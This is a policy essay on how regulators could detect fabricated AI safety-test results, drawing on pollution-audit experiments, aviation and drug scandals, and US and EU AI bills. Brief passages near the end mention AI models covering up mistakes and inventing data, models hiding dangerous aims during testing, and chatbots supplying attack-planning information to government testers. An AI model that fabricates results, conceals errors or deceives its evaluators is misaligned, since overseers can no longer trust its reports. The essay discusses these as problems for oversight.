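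Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was most likely to act on accurate reports about them. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their power, in over 70% of cases where emissions were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment can't show how much of this the random rechecks achieved, because the researchers introduced them together with the other changes. They doubt that rechecks alone would do much while a plant can still replace an honest auditor. But even under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a college had recently rechecked one of their plants. Reported pollution also rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers began paying for accuracy, although that comparison wasn't randomised.

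A 20% recheck rate is a considerable threat to an auditor who lies often, because one who files ten false readings has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one rechecked. Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. The researchers therefore averaged each auditor's mismatches before setting the auditor's pay.

### Choosing whom to inspect

The second experiment ran at the same time, on about 960 plants in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, with the extra inspections assigned by chance rather than by officials. Those plants complied only slightly more often than the rest.

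The extra inspections achieved so little probably because they went to the wrong plants. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on random visits than on visits officials had chosen. When officials chose, they concentrated on the plants they expected to be dirtiest. They might inspect one of those ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year.

Duflo and colleagues then used the results to model how officials choose their targets. In the model's simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits comes directly from the experiment. The officials chose this well despite having poor information about pollution, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

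The random checks in the two experiments had different purposes, so their results don't conflict. The colleges were checking auditors, who each reported on many plants and wanted to keep getting work. Knowing that any report might be rechecked could therefore affect every report an auditor wrote, including those that nobody rechecked. The extra inspectors were looking for pollution, which they couldn't reduce by visiting a clean plant.

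An AI regulator could use both methods. It could announce that it will recheck a random share of all submitted results, and let its officials decide which developers or results deserve a longer investigation. With so few frontier developers, it might examine every company and use its discretion mainly to choose among their tests. Officials would have little experience at first, so they would probably choose less well than Gujarat's inspectors did, but they could gradually learn from the random rechecks. Discretion also has risks that the experiment didn't test. Officials can use it to spare a favoured company or harass an unpopular one, much as New York's canvassers once threw out a county's votes.

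### What more checking costs, and what scandals leave out

Checking everything would be expensive in some industries. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told senators that taking back all the work it delegated would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending the existing system, so the estimate may be high, but nobody thought the FAA could do the work with the staff it had. The FDA does review every application for a generic drug, and by 2012 more than 2,500 were waiting. A typical approval took about two and a half years, which kept cheaper medicines from patients. Even so, the FDA's reviewers couldn't see that Ranbaxy was keeping test samples in refrigerators.

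Official checks can also miss defects. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that each new MAX needs before delivery and issued them itself. In January 2024, a nearly new MAX that the FAA had certified had a panel blow out over Oregon because Boeing's workers had left out four bolts.

Selective checks can cost much less. The Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant, but they say both figures rest on strong assumptions. Measuring a factory's water is also far simpler than testing whether an AI model can help with a biological weapon.

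Some investigations find false paperwork but little danger. The Japanese ministry retested Daihatsu's models and had cleared nearly all of them by spring 2024. MarketBeat (2023) reported no known accidents or deaths from the falsified tests. Daihatsu had nonetheless stopped shipping all its vehicles, and an analyst quoted by Free Malaysia Today thought the cost might be more than it could bear alone. When the British government tested 37 popular diesel models after the Volkswagen scandal, it found no similar cheating by other manufacturers, but the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The official test was therefore misleading even when manufacturers didn't cheat.

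The evidence on Ranbaxy's drugs is mixed. The company said that all 129 samples it verified had met their specifications. Rediff reported that in 2009 the FDA had no evidence that the drugs on sale were substandard. But the corrected data for one pending drug showed too much of an impurity, although the original report had recorded a pass.

We also can't infer from the scandals how often manufacturers lie. They became public because a researcher took measurements, an insider spoke up or people died. Frauds without any of these may never be discovered, and the many honest filings that certifiers were right to accept get little attention. The case of PIP's breast implants is limited as evidence in the same way.

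The first Gujarat experiment largely avoids this problem because the colleges remeasured plants whether or not anyone suspected them. But its 29% isn't a general rate of fabrication. The researchers didn't choose plants under the old rules entirely at random for rechecks, because they wanted to cover auditors who also worked under the new rules. They had also chosen to study a system that the regulator, auditors and plants already considered unreliable.

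## Can licensed private verifiers do the checking, and whom do their findings bind?

Most American proposals for checking frontier developers' results would give the work to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which a government licenses and the developers hire. This could help an AI regulator avoid the kind of staff shortages that limited the FAA and the FDA. But Gujarat's polluting plants also hired their own auditors, and the auditors reported much more honestly once the plants no longer chose or paid them.

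A private verifier's report can also affect people who did not commission it. If a licensed expert examines T4 and finds nothing wrong, a law might require judges to accept that finding, weigh it with other evidence or ignore it.

### The case for a market in verification

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls the idea "regulatory markets". According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, in her version governments license private regulators and hold them to safety standards, and developers must buy oversight from them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

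Supporters argue that officials understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that any rules officials write will soon be out of date. Legislators can more easily agree on an outcome, such as a ban on models that seriously help anyone build a biological weapon, than on which 200 biology problems to use as a test. Verifiers would choose the tests and could replace them without waiting for a new law. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom (2026), wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

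Competition between verifiers could make tests better or more lenient, though, because a developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous will pay for a better test, while one that only wants a certificate will prefer an easier one. Supporters rely on licensing to keep lenient verifiers out, so the government still needs enough expertise to recognise leniency, even if it needs fewer experts than it would to examine every model itself.

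### How California dropped the liability shield

California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over harm from their models if they met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state's Attorney General. Developers would have had a strong reason to volunteer for certification. They would also have had a stronger reason to fabricate results, because a false 6% could have helped Tarnfield defeat a claim by T4's victims.

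A later version, which GovBuddy's summary still describes, would have created a state commission to oversee AI and designate verifiers. The law the governor signed in September 2026 has neither the commission nor the shield. AI Frontiers described the bill as having failed, but it became law without the shield.

Under the new law, the Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. It must consider, among other things, whether a verifier has made material misrepresentations in audit reports. A verifier may charge the company it audits "reasonable market rates", as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

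The law doesn't give verifiers a right to see anything, so a verifier would get Tarnfield's raw logs only if its contract with Tarnfield allowed it. The state doesn't automatically receive the verifier's findings. Each verifier sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It may redact parts of this report.

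Because an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", Tarnfield could tell a jury that an auditor had examined T4, and the victims could reply with the 29% log or show that the auditor had never seen it. The rule covers any audit that follows a standard identified under the law, apparently even if the auditor has no state designation. It also refers only to the fact that an audit took place, so it doesn't favour a developer that passed.

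A Connecticut law enacted in spring 2026 allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five verifiers in a pilot lasting several years. AI Frontiers reports that their certification would help a company in court but not shield it entirely.

Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a registry of AI auditors. Its 2025 text would require auditors to enrol with the Government Operations Agency before carrying out audits required by state law. The agency would publish information about them and let the public report misconduct. A registry helps customers identify an auditor and find out where to complain, but enrolment isn't evidence that the auditor does good work.

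### What verifiers could see under the FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released on 4 June 2026 (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The sponsors split it into 11 bills because it ran to 269 pages and might have had to go through eight House committees (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Its rules on catastrophic risk became the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July.

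The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee verifiers. It would also provide for two kinds of outside examination of companies that have trained models using more than 10^26 operations.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Size over the past three years | Revenue above $50 million; at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion; at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
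| Examiner | An independent auditor, who needs no licence | A licensed verifier, in addition to the auditor |
| Main question | Does the company follow its framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
| Examiner's access | Unredacted materials, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work | Same |
| Government's access | A redacted report, though the Under Secretary may also get the full one | The full report and supporting materials, on request |

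The verifier could therefore ask a very large developer for the logs of every biology run and question its engineers. The developer could impose security rules only if it tailored them narrowly to protect its secrets, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on access in its report. The verifier would send the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hold back an unfavorable one.

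The bill does not expressly require a verifier to repeat a developer's tests. To get a licence, each verifier must submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments. Whether anyone reran the 200 biology problems would depend on the plan and those requirements. But the lead assessor must certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and so has good reason to look at the raw logs before signing.

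For developers that are large but not very large, the bill is inconsistent about which version of the audit report the government gets. One provision gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted version. Another requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any document it publishes with redactions, and the audit report is one of the documents it must publish. The Under Secretary would probably get both versions and the Attorney General only the redacted one. Even the unredacted report wouldn't include the underlying logs, which the bill lets the government demand only from a very large developer or its verifier.

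The verifier's task also involves a value judgment, because the bill defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one that ensures a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A test might measure how much T4 helps someone make a weapon, but it can't determine how much of that danger is worth accepting for T4's other uses. Two competent verifiers could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the mitigation is acceptable.

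### What happens after a bad report

Suppose a verifier discovers the 29% run and recommends more safeguards. If Tarnfield were a very large developer, it would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarnfield would send the Under Secretary a summary that included this opinion.

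Tarnfield could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or for a material misrepresentation in its summary. But the bill does not clearly require it to adopt the safeguards. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", though that phrase appears in a list of rules about verifiers, so it may not apply to developers.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only on finding an *imminent catastrophic risk*. A verifier that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but its report would not be conclusive either way. The Secretary would decide whether to suspend the model, and could do so even after a favourable report. In a hearing on an emergency order, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix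 problems earlier.

The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This is an express power to look behind a verifier's conclusions, and it doesn't require evidence of fraud. However, a licensed verifier would do the work, not the Under Secretary's staff. The order could go to the developer, which might hire the same verifier again. It could also go to "a licensed IVO", which seems to allow the Under Secretary to choose a different verifier. A different verifier would be a far better check on one that had been careless or too friendly to the developer.

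A verifier would have its own duty to correct the record. It would have seven days to file a supplemental report if new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, or if it discovered that one of the developer's summaries was inaccurate or materially misleading. The former Tarnfield employee's log could therefore reopen a finished assessment if it reached the verifier.

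However, FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. Obernolte has a separate bill to protect whistleblowers, but it had not advanced by late November.

### Losing a licence and avoiding a lawsuit

The Under Secretary's rules would have to require revoking a verifier's licence if, among other reasons, it departs from its approved plan in a way that materially impairs its work, loses its independence or uses obsolete methods. A verifier could also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

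There is no exception for a verifier that a developer has deceived. If Tarnfield forged its logs and its verifier believed them, the verifier could still lose its licence once the forgery was discovered. This is stricter than *Schmitt*, which required a certifier only to react to warning signs. It gives verifiers a strong reason to test a developer's honesty, but it could deter competent companies from doing the work. The Under Secretary might also never learn that a model's safeguards were inadequate unless something went wrong.

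The bill is much more lenient toward verifiers when people who have been harmed want to sue. Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other products for public health emergencies. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct. Because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury, a company that lost billions of dollars in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier even for willful misconduct.

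Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt a verifier whose fees were tiny compared with the damage, and few companies might apply for a licence. But the immunity removes one of the few ways to penalise a verifier's carelessness when the government has missed it. The PIP patients who sued TÜV in France had to prove only negligence. Developers would get no comparable immunity, so T4's victims could still sue Tarnfield.

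### The bill's uncertain future

The bill has six listed sponsors, three from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress might combine the 11 bills in time for a December vote.

One obstacle is that the July text would prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of the text's targets. Illinois might lose its audit requirement before any developer has been audited.

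On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own bill on testing and auditing. The full text of Trahan's revision had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Trahan's bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

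### Who should choose the verifier?

AI Frontiers' main objection to these plans is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This conflict of interest could be especially severe in such a small market. If three verifiers shared six very large developers equally, each would lose half its clients by offending one. Credit-rating agencies faced a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take the work to a competitor, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

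The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by requiring rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and yearly reports from Congress's audit office on whether verifiers are independent of the AI industry. The threat of losing a licence should also give verifiers some reason to be strict. But the bill's ban on payment that depends on the result covers only the yearly compliance audit, and the bill leaves the equivalent rule for licensed verifiers to the Under Secretary. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. The Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two other companies could take over the work.

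AI Frontiers' essay, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) republished, proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer would have a financial reason to check submitted results, because if it accepted a false 6% from Tarnfield, it might charge too little and then have to pay for the harm. Insurers have sometimes done this kind of checking well. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent its own inspectors to examine them.

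Insuring frontier models would be harder. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. An insurer also has little financial reason to worry about losses above its policy limit. American nuclear plants carry about $500 million of private liability cover per site and rely on an industry-wide pool beyond that. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in property damage.

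Fabricated results could also leave victims unpaid, because insurers can often cancel a policy retrospectively if the customer lied about something material when applying. An insurer might therefore check too little at the start and look for the lie only after a disaster, when finding it would save money. A law could require the insurer to pay victims anyway and recover the money from the developer, which would give the insurer a better reason to examine the logs before selling the policy.

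*Government examiners.* Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to do the checking first. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that federal teams test models while a standing group of examiners inspects each developer's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. ARI wants both because tests can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while examiners can discover that a developer never ran an evaluation.

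Private verifiers would join the checking only if the government certified that there were enough competent ones for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks. At first, government examiners and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine the developer. Later, two private verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government, could replace most government examinations. If their findings differed markedly, there would be a review.

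The developers' fees would go through a government-run fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one client. These rules resemble the reforms that worked in Gujarat. ARI would also reduce verifiers' legal protection as the government relied on them more, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give them immunity from the start. Passing an examination would never protect a developer from lawsuits.

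ARI would let private verifiers check whether a developer followed its framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework was adequate. That division seems sensible, since judging adequacy involves deciding how much risk the public should accept. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers assess both compliance and adequacy.

Finding enough federal examiners would be difficult. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers, but it doesn't estimate the staff or money required. It accepts that the government probably couldn't keep up indefinitely as the number of developers and kinds of risk grew. Government examiners also answer to politicians, and an administration that didn't want to slow the industry could tell them to look less closely. AP reported that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by AI companies.

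### The promises of September 2026

Companies have meanwhile volunteered to let outsiders evaluate them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside frontier companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. At the end of the month, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which includes safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

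An embedded evaluator could be very useful against selective reporting. If Tarnfield runs its biology test five times and files only one result, an evaluator who was present will know that four are missing.

But neither promise gives an outsider a legal right to a particular record, and the accord is not enforceable. A company could restrict an evaluator's access or end the arrangement after a disagreement. If it publicly claimed to have independent evaluators while preventing them from doing their work, the FTC might treat the claim as deceptive, as it has with broken privacy promises. That would punish the misleading claim but wouldn't compel the company to publish the evaluators' findings.

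### Who may challenge an approval obtained by fraud?

If Tarnfield deceived a federal regulator, the people T4 harmed might want to sue over the deception itself. The Supreme Court blocked a claim of this kind in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients said that bone screws implanted in their spines had injured them. The FDA had refused to clear the screws for spinal use. The manufacturer and its consultant, Buckman, then obtained clearance by describing the screws as intended for arm and leg bones. The patients argued that if the companies had told the truth, the FDA wouldn't have cleared the screws and the injuries wouldn't have happened.

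All nine justices agreed that the patients could not sue under state law for fraud on the FDA. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates is a federal matter. The FDA had its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and needed to be free to decide how to use them. If juries could second-guess those decisions, companies might also send the agency many unnecessary documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

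Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the patients' claim failed for a narrower reason, that the FDA had never found fraud or removed the screws from the market. If it had, a lawsuit would have supported the agency's decision. The majority didn't adopt this distinction, but its ruling still left patients free to bring other claims, for instance that a manufacturer had made a device carelessly.

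The problem is harder when a law protects approved products but makes an exception for fraud. Michigan used to shield drug makers from lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs unless they had lied to get the approval. One federal appeals court held in 2004 that patients could use the exception only if the FDA itself had found fraud. Another held in 2006 that patients could try to prove the fraud in court themselves. The Supreme Court split four to four in *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* (2008), so it didn't settle the question. An AI liability shield with a similar exception could lead to the same dispute over who decides whether the developer lied.

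*Buckman* wouldn't stop a Californian from challenging an audit under SB 813, because the case protects federal agencies from interference by state law and SB 813 involves a state agency.

Under the FRONTIER Act, T4's victims could probably still claim that Tarnfield built or released the model negligently. A claim that Tarnfield defrauded the Under Secretary would be much riskier. Tarnfield would cite *Buckman* and point to the Under Secretary's power to order new assessments and the Attorney General's power to seek fines. The victims could answer that the bill also lets state attorneys general sue, so Congress would not have left enforcement to federal officials alone. They could add that the Under Secretary licenses verifiers but doesn't approve models, so their lawsuit wouldn't overturn any federal approval of T4. But neither argument shows that Congress wanted private citizens to sue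 over false filings, and a court could easily decide that only public officials may do so.

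## Can certification stay separate from investigation when results may be fabricated?

If only public officials may act against a false filing, a legislature has to decide which officials should look for false filings. It could tell the Office of AI Safety to certify Tarnfield's filing and leave doubts about the 6% to other officials, or it could make the Office investigate them too.

### Four ways to divide the work

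The simplest rule is for the Office to accept every complete filing. Tarnfield would know what to send and when to expect an answer, and a rival with friends in government couldn't get the filing held up. The Office would need clerks instead of a laboratory. The rule can also help expose a liar later, because a developer that has signed its figures, stated its settings and filed a hash of its model can't easily change its story. *Position* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable compliance documents, makes a good version of this argument. If software can check the claims in a filing, deception becomes harder and false claims become "provable rather than merely disputable".

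The main objection is that a certificate may give false assurance. Software can confirm that a file matches its hash, but not that Tarnfield's engineers ran the biology test. Even *Position* treats such filings as a minimum, to which regulators can add audits and spot checks. Customers who see an official certificate may stop doing their own checks, so a certificate based on unchecked results could leave them worse off than no certificate.

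Under Georgia's election law, officials accept the filing and refer suspicions to another body. Under a similar rule, the Office would certify on time and send the former employee's log to an attorney general, who has subpoena power and trained investigators. The attorney general also has no earlier decision to defend, whereas an office investigating a filing it has already certified may be reluctant to find its own mistake.

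But T4 would stay on sale throughout the investigation. The FDA took three years after inspecting Ranbaxy's factory to apply its fraud policy, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. Investigating before certifying also causes delay, but the delay harms different people. North Carolina's elections board, which can both investigate and certify, declined to certify a congressional race in November 2018 because of suspected fraud with absentee ballots. It ordered a new election the next February. The apparent winner never took the seat, but the district had no representative until September 2019.

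An authority could instead accept most filings and investigate only when a defined trigger occurs. This saves staff time and makes it harder to single out an unpopular company, because a court can check whether the trigger occurred. ARI would let a safety incident or a whistleblower's report prompt a "for-cause" examination, in addition to scheduled ones. The EU sets a fairly low bar for its scientific panel to alert the AI Office. The panel needs "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*.

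A developer that fabricates results carefully can avoid most triggers, though. If the Office announces that it will examine every score within five points of the limit, a dishonest Tarnfield will report 6% instead of 19%. A scientific panel's experts will also have the least reason to suspect a model with low scores. Random selection is the one trigger that a developer can't avoid by inventing better numbers, so any system of triggers should probably include it.

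The remaining design lets the authority investigate at will. Developers can't plan around these investigations, and officials can follow a hunch, as Gujarat's inspectors did with some success. Officials can also learn a lot by running their own tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got attack-planning information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini And Grok Helped Plan Attacks In Under 12 Hours* (2026). GAO doesn't certify chatbots, so this is also an example of checking by a separate body. But such tests can't show whether a developer reported its earlier results truthfully.

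If officials can investigate without a reason, they might pursue a company because it has criticised the president and leave a donor alone. Even an inquiry that finds nothing can cost a developer a lot of money and delay a release. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI has a reason to stress the problem, because it wants Congress to write the criteria. The president's June order also didn't authorise mandatory preclearance. If officials are using informal pressure instead, developers will find it hard to challenge in court.

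This objection is much stronger against a power to block models than against a power to investigate them. A legislature could give officials wide discretion to demand logs and rerun tests, but let them stop a release only on grounds set out in the law.

### What a certificate proves

How much a certificate proves depends on how many models meet the standard and how often the developers of the others lie. Suppose the Office certifies any model with a reported score below 20%. Let *s* be the share of models that really meet this standard, and *f* the share of failing developers who fabricate a passing result. The chance that a certified model meets the standard is then:

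*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*)

With *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.25, the chance that a certified model actually passed is 0.8 / 0.85, or about 94%. Out of 100 models, 80 pass and 20 fail. Developers get certificates for five of the failing models by fabricating results, and they report the other 15 failures honestly. If checks catch 60% of the fabrications, two false certificates remain, and the chance rises to 80 / 82, or about 98%.

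Customers who knew only that 80% of models meet the standard would learn something from an unchecked certificate, because the 15 models whose developers admitted failure would not have one. But this depends on those developers being honest. The table shows what happens when fewer of them admit failure.

| Models that meet the standard | Failing developers who fabricate | Certified models that meet it, without checks | With checks that catch 60% of fabrications |
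|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 94% | 98% |
| 80% | 100% | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 25% | 80% | 91% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 71% |

If every failing developer lies, an unchecked certificate proves nothing, because every model gets one.

These values of *s* and *f* are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for frontier models. The formula assumes that every model that meets the standard gets a certificate, that every fabrication works unless a check catches it, and that checks never reject an honest result. It also assumes that checking doesn't make developers more honest. That is probably too pessimistic, because the Gujarat experiment suggests that people lie less when they expect someone to recheck their work.

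The formula leaves out false results that the developer doesn't know about. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports six incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the company's models behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, including covering up mistakes and making up data. If Tarnfield used an AI agent to run its biology test and the agent invented the answers, the company could file a false score in good faith. Suppose such errors give passing scores to three of the 15 models whose developers would otherwise have admitted failure. The chance that a certified model meets the standard falls from 94% to 91%. Checks that catch 60% of the deliberate lies but none of the errors only bring it back to 94%. Repeating the test could catch both, but questioning staff about fraud wouldn't reveal an error that nobody had noticed.

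A certificate can also include claims that no test could support. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model hiding a dangerous aim during testing produces the same results as a model without one. They think ordinary tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on a particular ability. They want laws to limit the weight given to test results, and evaluators to examine models' internal workings as well. They cite a study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. But those detectors needed access that outside evaluators don't normally get. Without that access, the 94% is at best the chance that a model would score below 20% on this test, a much weaker claim than that the model is safe.

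### When fabrication pays

Suppose Tarnfield would earn an extra $500 million by releasing T4 without the safeguards that an honest score would require. If Tarnfield cares only about money, it has a reason to fabricate the score when that gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

A $1 million fine never deters Tarnfield, even if detection is certain. The California Legislature cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million before passing the bill, but $10 million wouldn't have been enough either. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for each violation after the first, so a court would have to count 168 separate violations before the total exceeded Tarnfield's gain.

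The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is far more serious, at $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. It deters fabrication only if the Commission imposes the maximum and the chance of detection exceeds 500 / 600, or about 83%.

In the example so far, Tarnfield keeps its $500 million even when it is caught. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) models a company that loses the gain and also pays a penalty if it is caught lying. Ignoring the cost of preparing the report, the chance of detection then has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty to deter lying. Revoking T4's certificate could take away Tarnfield's gain in roughly this way if it couldn't legally sell T4 without one. But a late revocation would prevent only the sales Tarnfield hadn't yet made.

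| What Tarnfield loses if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| $1 million fine | Even certainty is not enough |
| $1 million fine and the whole gain | 99.8% |
| $600 million fine | 83% |
| $600 million fine and half the gain | 59% |
| $600 million fine and the whole gain | 45% |
| $1 million fine, the whole gain and $1 billion in other trade | 33% |
| $600 million fine, the whole gain and $1 billion in other trade | 24% |

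If checks catch 60% of fabrications, the European fine will deter Tarnfield when combined with early revocation, but not alone. With both penalties, fewer developers whose systems fail would fabricate results, so a certificate would be stronger evidence that a system had passed.

The last two rows suggest that losing customers could matter more than a fine. A regulator can't easily control that threat, because customers have to learn about the fraud and have another supplier to switch to. They may never learn about it if the authority keeps its findings confidential. A company close to bankruptcy may also ignore any penalty larger than its remaining assets.

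Personal liability works differently, because the person who signs a false statement usually receives only a small part of the company's gain and may not think a bonus is worth a prison sentence. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early version of a bill that the governor later vetoed, would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. But a false statement is perjury only if the signer knows it is false, so a cautious officer might avoid asking how T4 got its 6%. A duty to make reasonable inquiries before signing would remove some of the protection that ignorance gives.

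### What separation requires

Certification can stay separate from investigation if four conditions hold:

- A second body has access to the developer's records, staff and model.
- Evidence of fabrication has a route to that body.
- Someone can act on the evidence before the harm is irreversible.
- The certificate is revocable.

Each condition depends on the others. An investigator with excellent access may never open a case if no evidence arrives, and a well-founded case achieves little if T4 has already helped someone make a weapon. If the certificate cannot be revoked, Tarnfield can keep showing it to customers after the Office knows the score was false.

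| Condition | Elections | American state laws | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second body with access | Courts, which can usually order a recount of paper ballots | Attorneys general, who can subpoena records but have no clear right to test a model | The AI Office can demand records and test models, but it also receives the filings |
| Route for evidence | Losing candidates, recounts, reports to prosecutors | Employees, with protection that varies by state | Anonymous reports, complaints from other companies, the scientific panel |
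| Action before irreversible harm | Usually possible | Doubtful | Possible, including before formal proceedings |
| Revocable certificate | Courts can overturn a certified result | No safety certificate to revoke | No certificate, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

Elections come closest to meeting all four conditions. In Miami, courts removed the mayor about four months after the November 1997 election because of widespread absentee-ballot fraud, and gave the office to his opponent. Losing candidates have a strong reason to bring such a case, and a city can undo most of what the wrong mayor does in four months.

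The American state laws fall well short. Their attorneys general might use older laws on unlawful business practices to get a court to stop a release, but they would have to persuade a judge quickly, and the frontier laws have no procedure for it. The official routes for evidence also start late. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can pass reports of critical safety incidents to other agencies, and the new New York office can send them to the attorney general, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. But most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, so a fabricated test score wouldn't normally produce a report. At least these states don't issue a safety certificate that could mislead anyone. If a state added one without fixing the other problems, it would repeat Europe's mistake with PIP's breast implants.

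The EU does better, but it isn't really an example of separation, since the AI Office both receives developers' reports and investigates them. It can accept a report without vouching for it and demand the logs the next day. The European rules therefore support giving an investigator strong access and the power to act fast, but they don't show that the investigator has to be a separate body.

Even the EU can't reverse every kind of release. If T4 runs only on Tarnfield's servers, an order to switch it off will stop further misuse, but if Tarnfield has published the weights, people will have copies that the EU can't recall. For a model whose weights will be published, accepting the filing and investigating later can't satisfy the third condition, so someone has to look behind the results before release. The investigator could work for a different agency, but the certifier would have to wait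 for the findings.

A certificate should probably also expire without anyone having to revoke it. Brundage and colleagues argue that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. If Tarnfield gave T4 new tools, T4's certificate would lapse and Tarnfield would have to apply again.

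### Insiders as a source of evidence

Insiders helped expose both Ranbaxy and Daihatsu, and they are likely to be just as important in AI. If each person at Tarnfield who knows about a fabricated result has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 41% when five people know and 88% when 20 know. But colleagues influence each other's decisions to report, and a careful fraudster will tell as few people as possible.

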